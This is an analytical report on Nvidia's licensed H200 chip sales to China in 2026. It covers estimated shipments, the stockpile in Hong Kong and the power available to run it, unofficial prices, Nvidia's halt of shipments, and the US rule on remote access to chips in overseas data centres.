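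In September 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee topped Epoch AI's list of the largest AI data centres, with an estimated 946 MW for computing hardware. By November it had fallen behind New Carlisle, a site Amazon built for Anthropic, at 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's site in Abilene was third with 824 MW. The H200 servers would use 1.4% as much power as Colossus 2 and 1.2% as much as New Carlisle. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and an error of that size would still leave the H200 servers using a small fraction of either site's power.

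The gap in computing speed is wider, because newer chips do more work per watt. Analysts often compare data centres in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. An H200 counts as one, since the measure ignores its larger and faster memory. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) puts Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) puts that at 7% of Colossus 2, which implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2. ByteDance's or Tencent's batch would be 12% of the Huawei site but less than 1% of Colossus 2.

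If all of Colossus 2 trained one model at 40% utilisation, it could finish the 90-day run in about 19 hours. Owners rarely use a site this way, and coordinating so many chips would lower the utilisation. A batch of 10,000 H200s would have been small even two years earlier, when the largest AI data centre had 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The largest site's computing capacity has doubled about every seven months since August 2024.

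Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it spends the price of 10,000 H200s every two and a half days. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together expected to invest up to $725 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres and equipment for AI. That is ten times the higher figure that ByteDance was considering.

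Despite these comparisons, a competent Chinese laboratory could use 10,000 H200s to train a strong model in three months, inside China and on hardware that both governments had approved. Most of the power in an American company's data centres goes to serving customers and to research, and a single training run may use only a small part of it. Kaplan's disclosure also makes the batch look more useful than it would have a year earlier, when outsiders believed that models like Opus 4 took several times as much computation.

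Comparing single training runs understates the advantage of the larger American fleets, which can also run more experiments at once. Anthropic kept most of its models below 10²⁶ FLOP by finding better training methods, and researchers find those methods by running many experiments. McCandlish said that computing power remains important to this research and that AI systems are doing more of the work, which adds to the demand for chips. A company with a million H100-equivalents can test a hundred ideas at once, each on a cluster as large as ByteDance's whole delivery. ByteDance would have to test them one after another or use its chips abroad.

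## August to early November 2026: other buyers and the stockpile in Hong Kong

The Financial Times' sources expected a few other Chinese technology companies to get shipments like those of ByteDance and Tencent. This had probably happened by early November. In the Reuters story of 5 November carried by AsiaOne, one person said that several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. "Several" may include ByteDance and Tencent, so there may have been only one new recipient.

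Neither Reuters nor the Financial Times named a third company, and no Chinese company has confirmed a delivery. Alibaba is the most likely candidate, because it had an American licence and officials had told it before July to expect permission. Officials had told DeepSeek the same, but it is an AI laboratory and few people would call it a major internet company. JD.com had a licence, but The Information did not list it among the companies that could expect permission.

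Beijing could have allowed deliveries to many more companies within the 200,000 chips that officials were considering. Washington had licensed about ten Chinese buyers by May and three more in July, and 10,000 chips for each would have totaled about 130,000.

### What Nvidia's sales to China imply

Nvidia's accounts offer a better check, since they cover every licensed sale and come from the company itself. Colette Kress told investors on 17 November that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-centre products to China in the quarter ended 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was 2.2% of the $107.6 billion that NVIDIA earned from data centres in the quarter. Kress did not say how many chips Nvidia had sold. At the reported price of about $27,000 each, the number would be:

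$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 89,000 chips

This is only an estimate, because Nvidia has not published the price. It is more than four times the 20,000 chips in the August report, enough for almost nine batches of 10,000.

The previous quarter's sales were much smaller. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said that H200s for customers based in China had brought in less than 1% of the $89 billion in data-centre revenue. That is less than $890 million, or 33,000 chips at the same price. The quarter ended on 26 July, about three weeks before the Financial Times published its report. The 20,000 chips for ByteDance and Tencent would have cost $540 million, which is below that limit, so Nvidia could have shipped all of them before the quarter closed. In that case the 89,000 chips came on top of the 20,000. But "less than 1%" also fits a much smaller amount, and Kessler was still calling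 the exports trivial on 14 July.

The price is the weakest part of the estimate. Nvidia also sells complete servers, which cost more per chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts the DGX H200, Nvidia's own eight-chip server, at about $450,000, but notes that nobody outside the trade knows what Chinese customers pay. Nvidia might also have added the 25% tariff to its price. The table shows the estimated number of chips under each assumption.

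| Assumed revenue per chip | Basis | Chips sold, quarter to 25 October | Chips sold, quarter to 26 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| $27,000 | Reported price | 89,000 | under 33,000 |
| $33,750 | Reported price plus a 25% tariff | 71,000 | under 26,000 |
| $56,250 | DGX H200, complete server | 43,000 | under 16,000 |

In August, Kress said the H200 shipments were lowering Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the products, which may mean that Nvidia was paying the tariff itself. Nvidia's overall margin was 75%, so its products cost about a quarter of their price to make. If the same was true of the H200, and Nvidia paid a tariff of another quarter without raising the price, the margin on the chip would fall to 50%. Expensive memory could have had a similar effect, so her remark is not enough to establish who bore the tariff.

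Price alone cannot explain the gap between Nvidia's accounts and the August report. If the $2.4 billion came from 20,000 chips, Nvidia would have earned $120,000 per chip, twice the per-chip price of a complete DGX server. The "Hopper" category could include other products, such as the H20, but Beijing had been discouraging companies from buying those since 2025. Nvidia therefore almost certainly sold many more H200s than ByteDance and Tencent had reportedly received by August.

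Some of the extra chips probably went to new buyers on the mainland, as Reuters' source suggests, or to ByteDance and Tencent in a second delivery. Others may have stayed in Hong Kong. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so Nvidia presumably counted a licensed sale there as a sale to China. Although the accounts are good evidence that Nvidia sold more chips, they do not separate the two destinations, so they are poor evidence that Beijing let the chips into the mainland.

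In August, Nvidia forecast revenue of $108 billion for the quarter, assuming it would sell no data-centre computing products to China, even though some H200s were already on their way there.

### The 600,000 chips

Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting to go to the mainland. At the reported price, they would be worth $16.2 billion. The stockpile was 30 times as large as the August deliveries and at least three times the total limit that Beijing had considered in July.

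Reuters did not report who owned the chips. Nvidia's accounts suggest that buyers had not paid for most of them. Licensed sales in the two quarters to October came to at most $3.3 billion, or about 122,000 chips at $27,000 each. Even if all of those had stayed in Hong Kong, Nvidia would not have booked a sale to China for the other 478,000. They probably still belonged to Nvidia, or to a distributor outside China. The Financial Times reported in August that Nvidia held about 500,000 H200s, mainly for Chinese customers, and the two figures may largely refer to the same chips.

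It is harder to explain why so many chips would be in Hong Kong. Exporting them under licence would have cost about $4 billion in American tariffs. Kessler's testimony also implies that nearly all of them left after the middle of July, when Beijing was discussing approvals for fewer than 200,000. Nvidia might have shipped them anyway in the hope that Beijing would approve more. The American licences covered about 750,000 chips by May, enough to allow this.

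Alternatively, Reuters' sources may have been counting chips set aside for delivery through Hong Kong, some of them still in Taiwan or the United States. The indirect routes that three people described to Reuters carried only small quantities, so smuggling is unlikely to explain the stockpile. The 600,000 figure is more reliable as a rough measure of how many chips Nvidia had ready for China than as a count of those in Hong Kong's warehouses.

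### How many chips Hong Kong can power

Chinese regulators had told companies that they could run their H200s in Hong Kong, which would have let them use the stockpile without importing it into the mainland, but the territory did not have enough data-centre capacity. TechRepublic, citing Tom's Hardware, puts Hong Kong's installed capacity at about 581 megawatts (MW). That figure is plausible, since Knight Frank's *Data Centres* (2026), a property consultancy's forecast, lists 533, 645 and 713 for Hong Kong, apparently in megawatts for successive years. Other tenants already use much of this capacity.

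At up to 10.2 kilowatts (kW) for each eight-chip server, the power needed for 100,000 and 600,000 chips is:

100,000 ÷ 8 × 10.2 kW ≈ 128 MW

600,000 ÷ 8 × 10.2 kW = 765 MW

| H200 chips | Chips alone | Complete servers | Share of Hong Kong's 581 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (one batch) | 7 MW | 13 MW | 2% |
| 75,000 (one company's American allowance) | 53 MW | 96 MW | 16% |
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 128 MW | 22% |
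| 600,000 (the reported stockpile) | 420 MW | 765 MW | 132% |

These are maximum figures and exclude cooling. *NVIDIA H200 China Shipment 2026* (2026), by the AI chip rental company Spheron, gives a similar figure of 94 MW for 75,000 chips.

Hong Kong could not run the whole stockpile even if every other tenant moved out, but a single batch of 10,000 chips needs only about 2% of the territory's capacity. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* describes Hong Kong as unable to power the licensed chips. That is true of the full American allowances, but Hong Kong could power some smaller clusters.

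A company would still have to find the right building. Four H200 servers in one rack draw about 41 kW, which requires stronger power supplies and cooling than ordinary office computing. Servers used for training also have to be close together, so 13 MW of vacant capacity scattered over a dozen buildings would be of little use. *Asia Pacific Data Centre Investment Hits Record High* (2026), by the property services company CBRE, describes a widening gap in Hong Kong between modern and older data centres. It says future growth depends partly on whether the city can support "higher-density facilities", which can power and cool more equipment in the same space.

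Mainland technology companies were already among the main tenants of Hong Kong's data centres, along with banks and cloud providers. CBRE expected vacancy to fall over the 12 to 18 months after June 2026, because demand was strong and few new buildings were due. It estimated that data-centre capacity in Hong Kong and Singapore grew by around 6% to 8% in 2025. At 7% growth, Hong Kong would gain about 41 MW a year, enough for 32,000 H200s if nobody else took the space.

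Larger sites were under construction. Baxtel's directory, *Hong Kong Data Center Market*, lists four that are due to open between the end of 2026 and early 2028. Their combined 200 MW could power about 157,000 H200s. The largest project, at Sandy Ridge in the north of the territory, will have 240 MW for computing equipment, according to Blackridge Research's *Top 5 Largest Data Center Projects in Hong Kong*. That would be enough for 188,000 chips, but CBRE does not expect the site to start operating until 2029, when the H200 will be five years old.

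Spheron argues that the lack of power in Hong Kong was probably the real reason so few licensed chips were in use. But the power supply there mattered only because Beijing was keeping the chips in Hong Kong. Beijing could have removed the problem by approving imports to the mainland, which has far more data centres.

Companies could not easily take the chips to another country either. The American guidance of 31 May largely ruled out sending H200s to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, where CBRE says data-centre capacity grew 53% in 2025.

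### Using the chips from the mainland

Engineers in Shenzhen or Beijing can use chips in Hong Kong over cross-border network links, as The Next Web describes. A company would copy its training text and software to the Hong Kong data centre and start the training run from the mainland. During the run, the engineers would mostly receive error measurements and fault reports. Afterwards they would copy the finished weights back.

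Little of this needs a fast connection. The 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba used for Qwen3 would take up about 144 terabytes at roughly four bytes per token, and a 10-gigabit-per-second line could transfer them in 32 hours. The same line could send the 16-bit weights of a trillion-parameter model, which take up 2 terabytes, back to the mainland in less than half an hour.

Splitting one training run between Hong Kong and the mainland would be much harder. The 10-gigabit line carries 1.25 gigabytes per second in total, while a typical link between servers carries about 50 for each chip. A company with 10,000 H200s in each place could therefore use the two clusters for different models or experiments, but could not easily combine them into one cluster of 20,000.

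Remote use also complicates Beijing's reason for keeping the chips out. An H200 in Hong Kong can do the same training work for ByteDance as one in Shenzhen, which reduces ByteDance's need for Huawei's chips. The arrangement protects Huawei mainly because Hong Kong has too little power to run many H200s. Whether or not officials intended it, this shortage limited the use of Nvidia's chips much as an import quota would.

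The licence requirement already covered Hong Kong before BIS issued its guidance in May, and the H200 licences allow the chips to be used there. The Next Web therefore seems mistaken in suggesting that, without the guidance, a data centre in Hong Kong would have been a loophole in American law. A Chinese company that ran licensed chips in Hong Kong was following the rules of both governments. By August, however, BIS was reviewing how Chinese companies rented access to chips they could not legally own.

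### Unofficial prices

By the end of October, while the chips waited in Hong Kong, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. Servers with Blackwell chips were on offer for more than 20 million yuan.

Nvidia's price for a module of eight H200s was about 1.5 million yuan, a quarter of what the unofficial sellers were asking. The comparison is rough, because a server also contains processors, ordinary memory and network cards. The yearly increase fits earlier reporting, since a third of 6 million yuan is 2 million, close to the 1.75 million that Reuters reported for eight H200s on the grey market in December 2025.

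Reuters' source described an asking price, and EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) points out that this does not show anyone paid it. EconoTimes also found a public record of a cheaper offer. On 21 October, Northwestern Polytechnical University named a supplier for two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. That is about 2.3 times Nvidia's price per chip, compared with four times for the server quote. The cards were a version for ordinary servers, so the prices are not directly comparable.

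The university's record does not show where the cards came from or whether they arrived. The university is on the US Entity List, so it generally cannot receive controlled American technology without a special licence. That makes it an unlikely customer for an officially approved H200, and the supplier probably expected to get the cards from an intermediary.

Scarcity and a worldwide increase in memory costs both contributed to the higher prices. Kress told investors in August that memory costs had risen more than Nvidia expected. Nvidia had also removed more than half its Asian customers from an internal list of approved buyers in July, according to The Next Web, which may have cut off some intermediaries who supplied the mainland.

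Still, the gap between the official and unofficial prices gives some idea of what an import approval was worth. At 6 million yuan per server, 10,000 H200s would cost 7.5 billion yuan on the unofficial market, compared with about 1.9 billion from Nvidia. No company could have bought that many from intermediaries, who dealt in small quantities, and trying would have pushed the price up further.

### Orders for the RTX PRO 5500

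Chinese companies also turned to a weaker Nvidia product that they could buy without an American licence. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, relayed a Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards. Nvidia designed the card for powerful desktop computers, not for the large clusters that train frontier models. The three companies agreed to pay about $11,400 per card, or more than $35 billion in total. The same money would buy about 1.3 million H200s at the reported price.

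Nvidia told customers it could not guarantee the deliveries. One source said partners might receive only 5% to 10% of what they had asked for, which would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards for the three companies. Another said Nvidia could make at most 3 million of the cards in 2027, while orders from China alone had passed 6 million. Two sources expected Nvidia to reserve much of its manufacturing capacity at TSMC for Rubin chips.

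In any case, the graphics cards could not relieve the shortage in 2026, because Nvidia planned to send early samples in December and begin commercial deliveries in the first quarter of 2027. Nvidia had yet to make these cards, whereas it had hundreds of thousands of H200s ready but could not get them into the mainland.

The companies probably ordered more than they needed. A buyer who expects to receive a tenth of an order has a reason to ask for more, particularly if Nvidia divides its output in proportion to the requests. Chinese companies' orders for two million H200s by December 2025 may have been inflated in the same way. But even a much smaller order would mark a change from 2025, when Chinese companies showed little interest in a similar card, the RTX 6000D. According to Stan's summary, they had hoped Washington would allow stronger chips, but lost that hope as the restrictions continued.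 Demand in 2025 was also weak because China's internet regulator had effectively blacklisted the RTX 6000D.

The companies wanted the new cards mainly for inference, according to three sources. Trivium China had said that companies could buy H200s only if they ran inference on Chinese processors. But in Reuters' account of The Information's July report, carried by AsiaOne, Beijing only wanted companies to prioritise Chinese processors for inference, which would allow some use of American cards. The companies may also have ordered the cards before knowing whether Beijing would let them in. Either way, three of China's largest technology companies were prepared to spend billions of dollars on American hardware for work that Beijing preferred to have done on Chinese chips.

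## November and December 2026: Nvidia stops shipping and the US tightens remote access

On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on the quarterly earnings call that H200 deliveries to China had stopped. "We are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China," she said. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Nvidia's quarterly sales of these products to China had just reached a record $2.4 billion.

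Kress also said Nvidia had left the chips out of its sales forecast. That alone was weak evidence that sales had ended, because Nvidia had also left them out of its August forecast and then sold them anyway. Her statement that shipments had stopped was new, but she did not say when they stopped, and the last one could have left weeks before the call.

Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that Nvidia would stop selling the H200 in China and called the sales a loophole in the American ban. Both descriptions are slightly inaccurate. Kress referred to shipments rather than sales, so distributors such as Lenovo might still have had chips to deliver. Nvidia had also been selling the chips with licences that BIS issued under a published rule.

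### Why Nvidia stopped

Beijing's import limits are the best-documented explanation for why Nvidia stopped shipping. With about 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, Nvidia had little reason to send more. China had mostly refused the chips before Nvidia stopped, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA больше не будет продавать Китаю ускорители H200* (2026), a Russian summary of a TechCrunch story.

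But Beijing had restricted the chips since January, and Nvidia sold more of them in the autumn than ever before. The limits explain low sales better than they explain a complete stop. Beijing may have approved a fixed number of purchases, and Nvidia may have filled them all by mid-November. Kress would then have been describing the end of one round of approvals. Nobody has reported this, though it would fit the standard batches of 10,000.

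The change of leadership fits the timing better. Jensen Huang had negotiated the H200 arrangement with Trump and was its best-known defender. In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang Resigns After 33 Years, As Interim CEO Steps In* (Lilly, 2026) reports that he resigned as chief executive and left the board in the week before the call. His departure followed allegations about his private life, including one that he had a relationship with the head of a company under investigation over the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (CBS News, 2026) noted that the allegations brought more scrutiny of Nvidia's Chinese business.

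Kress had often resisted Huang's riskier AI bets, according to CNA's *Who is Colette Kress, the interim CEO replacing Jensen Huang at Nvidia* (2026). That makes a more cautious policy on China plausible, but it is weak evidence about the H200, since she had been finance chief throughout the sales.

On the day of the call, Nvidia also announced a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risk. Harvey Jones, the board's first chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story. The committee's creation suggests that the directors wanted less political risk, which would also have been a reason to end the shipments, though the committee itself was probably too new to have made that decision.

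Pressure was growing in Washington too. According to 황's *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진* (2026), Axios reported on 11 November that Trump had ordered tougher action against illegal chip shipments to China but that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had held it up. Four days later BIS released a rule against Chinese companies using American chips abroad. John Moolenaar welcomed it in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

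None of this legally required Nvidia to stop shipping. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists four main changes in the November rule, and none ends the January policy of considering H200 sales case by case. Nobody has reported that the government privately asked Nvidia to stop.

Stopping also cost Nvidia little, because the H200 sales were a tiny share of its data-centre revenue and, by Kress's account, lowered its profit margin. The most likely explanation is therefore that Beijing kept the sales small, and the scandal and the mood in Washington made them not worth continuing. If Beijing approved large imports and Nvidia still did not ship, that would be good evidence that politics mattered more.

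### How the remote-access rule works

Before November, a Chinese company could legally rent American chips that it was not allowed to buy. BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet fell outside its export rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could buy Blackwell chips and let ByteDance train models on them from Beijing.

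The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" chips, after an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence", but covers the same hardware as before. The rule regulates the rental of computing power by controlling chip exports. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide significant computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement still applies if they rent through an intermediary.

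"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H200 has 15,832 units and a top Blackwell chip at least 36,000, so the threshold is about:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H200s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 Blackwells

A batch of 10,000 H200s has about 13 times the computing power of the threshold, which is equivalent to 758 H200s. At 40% utilisation, 758 H200s would take almost four months to repeat the pretraining of Kimi K2, Moonshot's 2025 model, and nearly eight years to reach the compute Nesov estimates for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. A Chinese company could still rent enough computing power below the threshold for experiments and small models. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, considers the threshold low enough to cover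 almost any AI data centre.

Operators cannot avoid it by dividing the chips among several buildings, because BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres. These are networked sites that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a single system. A company could perhaps rent small clusters at unconnected sites, but it could not then combine them for one large training run.

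The rule also covers data centres that change customers after buying chips. If an operator buys chips for a Japanese bank and then rents them to Tencent, it needs a licence once the Chinese use passes the threshold. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above that level have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot easily shut down a foreign data centre, but it can cut off the operator's supply of new chips. It can also impose fines of up to $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, according to *美国芯片新规对东南亚数据中心投资的影响* (曾, 2026). Criminal penalties go up to $1 million and 20 years in prison.

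Under a separate requirement, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. BIS sees a high risk that chips sent to these countries will be diverted to unauthorised users. An earlier version of the requirement, which The Information described on 11 November, also listed Norway and South Africa.

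BIS will consider applications for data centres with Chinese customers case by case. This is formally milder than the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' own subsidiaries abroad, which BIS confirmed in May, but the practical difference depends on how many licences BIS grants.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. The exemption is valuable to ByteDance because TikTok depends on such a system, but it does not help the company train its Seed and Doubao language models.

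### Who wanted the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Together with the Axios report about Lutnick, this suggests that other parts of the administration had taken the initiative from the Commerce Department, which had defended the H200 sales in Congress.

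The US was already moving toward the rule before Huang resigned, though the scandal may have affected its timing. The House of Representatives had passed a bill on remote access in January, and the administration was considering limits by the end of August, as Wang (2026) reported in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*. By November, allegations that Nvidia chips had leaked to China through Megaspeed, one of Nvidia's large customers in Singapore, had added to the pressure.

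The rule also makes it harder for some chip designers, including Chinese ones, to have advanced processors made abroad, because it gives manufacturers fewer ways to show that a customer's chip is not a restricted data-centre product. This could increase demand for the chips already in China, though Huawei now relies mainly on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer.

### What ByteDance and Tencent could lose

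Both companies had planned to use far more computing power abroad than they received in the H200 batches. The table compares those plans with the threshold, assuming 36,000 units per Blackwell chip.

| Reported capacity | Chips | Multiple of the threshold | In a country where most chip exports need a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance in Malaysia (planned) | about 36,000 B200s | 108 | Yes |
| ByteDance in Indonesia (under consideration) | over 7,000 B200s | 21 | Yes |
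| Tencent in Osaka (shared) | up to 15,000 Blackwells | up to 45 | No |
| Tencent in Indonesia (planned) | 6,000 newer chips | 18 if Blackwells | Yes |

Every project is well above the threshold, even if Tencent uses only a small part of the Osaka cluster. The table gives an upper limit on the losses, because BIS could license some projects and ByteDance could use some chips for TikTok's recommendations. Chips that had not yet shipped are most at risk because the exporter needs a licence before sending them, while chips already running have until February.

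ByteDance stands to lose more computing power than Tencent. Its Malaysian cluster alone would have about eight times the computing power of its reported H200 delivery. Tencent's known capacity abroad is smaller, but the company also expects the restrictions to delay its next model.

Within days, banks slowed or paused financing for Asian data centres serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to a 25 November Bloomberg report cited in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026). Four loans worth a combined $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, though Bloomberg had found no cancelled loans. A delay can hurt a Chinese developer almost as much as a refusal, because the developer needs the computing power in time for its next model.

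Malaysia is especially exposed. It attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and projects that depend on Chinese demand are now at risk, according to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026). Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expected the restrictions to reduce demand for AI computing in existing and new data centres across the region. The government said on 12 November it was considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of powerful chips.

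Nvidia also stands to lose much more from the rule than from the end of H200 shipments. The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to ServerNews. A full year of H200 sales at the autumn rate would have brought in $9.6 billion. Kress disagreed about the effect on total revenue, saying that other customers wanted more of Nvidia's newest systems, Vera Rubin, than the company could supply. If she is right, the rule would mostly move chips from companies that rent computing power to Chinese firms to other buyers.

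### Chips in Hong Kong

The rule treats Hong Kong as part of China, so a Hong Kong company that rents chips in Singapore counts as a Chinese customer, as does a Hong Kong subsidiary of ByteDance or Tencent. The rule probably changes little for H200s in Hong Kong, because exporters already needed a licence to send them there. A company that received H200s under such a licence can presumably keep using them within the licence's conditions.

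The end of shipments matters more for the stockpile. Nvidia or its distributors probably still owned most of the 600,000 chips. If Nvidia counts a delivery within Hong Kong as a shipment to China, as American law does, it has ruled out delivering those chips to Chinese buyers even there. It is unclear from Kress's statement whether Nvidia would, with Beijing's permission, release chips that Chinese companies had already paid for.

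Nvidia could sell the remaining chips elsewhere, since the H200 is still useful for training and inference. But it could not reclaim the 25% tariff on chips that had already passed through the United States, and a sale to Malaysia or Singapore might now need a new licence. Selling to American buyers would be easier, though many want Blackwell or Rubin chips instead. Nvidia could also keep the stock in case both governments change their policies, but the H200 loses value each time Nvidia brings out a faster generation.

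### Chips already on the mainland

ByteDance and Tencent can keep using the H200s they have. Kress announced only an end to deliveries, and the November rule does not cancel the licences under which the chips presumably left the United States. The conditions of those licences still apply, including the ban on military use and the limits on who can use the chips remotely.

Repairs are less certain, because a replacement H200 from abroad would be another export to China, and Nvidia has not publicly said whether it makes an exception for faulty parts. Large training clusters break down often, as Meta's did, though not always because of a broken chip. The two companies could keep some of their 10,000 chips as spares or buy more from intermediaries at several times the official price, but either way the largest cluster they can run would shrink slowly.

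Software is a smaller problem in the short term. The programs on the chips keep working after Nvidia stops shipping hardware, and engineers can train a model for months without an update. Over several years, the lack of security fixes and support for new methods would matter more. American export rules also cover software and technical help for advanced chips, so Nvidia's engineers might not be able to offer the same support as they do elsewhere.

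For companies still waiting for a first batch, an import approval from Beijing is no longer enough. Washington had licensed about thirteen Chinese buyers by July, and most of them have no reported delivery. The RTX PRO 5500 cards that Chinese companies have ordered suit inference better than large training runs and will not arrive in quantity before 2027. The new rule also covers chips rented abroad. The remaining options are Huawei's chips, smaller clusters and the unofficial market.

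### The legal and diplomatic position in December

At the beginning of December, the January rule still allowed H200 sales to approved Chinese buyers, but Nvidia was not making any. The remote-access rule was in force, but BIS had issued it as an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public can comment. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to object, and BIS could then revise the text. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres to be important topics in the comments.

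Past rentals may also lead to disputes. Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier data-centre projects with Chinese users were legal. Operators can answer that BIS had twice concluded that its rules did not cover cloud computing.

On 17 November, China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The November rule threatens Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres for their most demanding training. Companies could use Blackwell chips there without buying them or bringing them into the mainland, which left the domestic market to Huawei. Beijing was not simply objecting that China needed more American chips, since it had wanted only small numbers of the older H200 offered under US licences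 and had kept most of them out.

BIS released the rule shortly before Trump was due to travel to Asia and meet Xi, according to a Reuters story cited in 박's *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (2026). The two presidents then discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Even with such guardrails, H200 sales would restart only if Nvidia resumed shipping and Beijing approved more imports.
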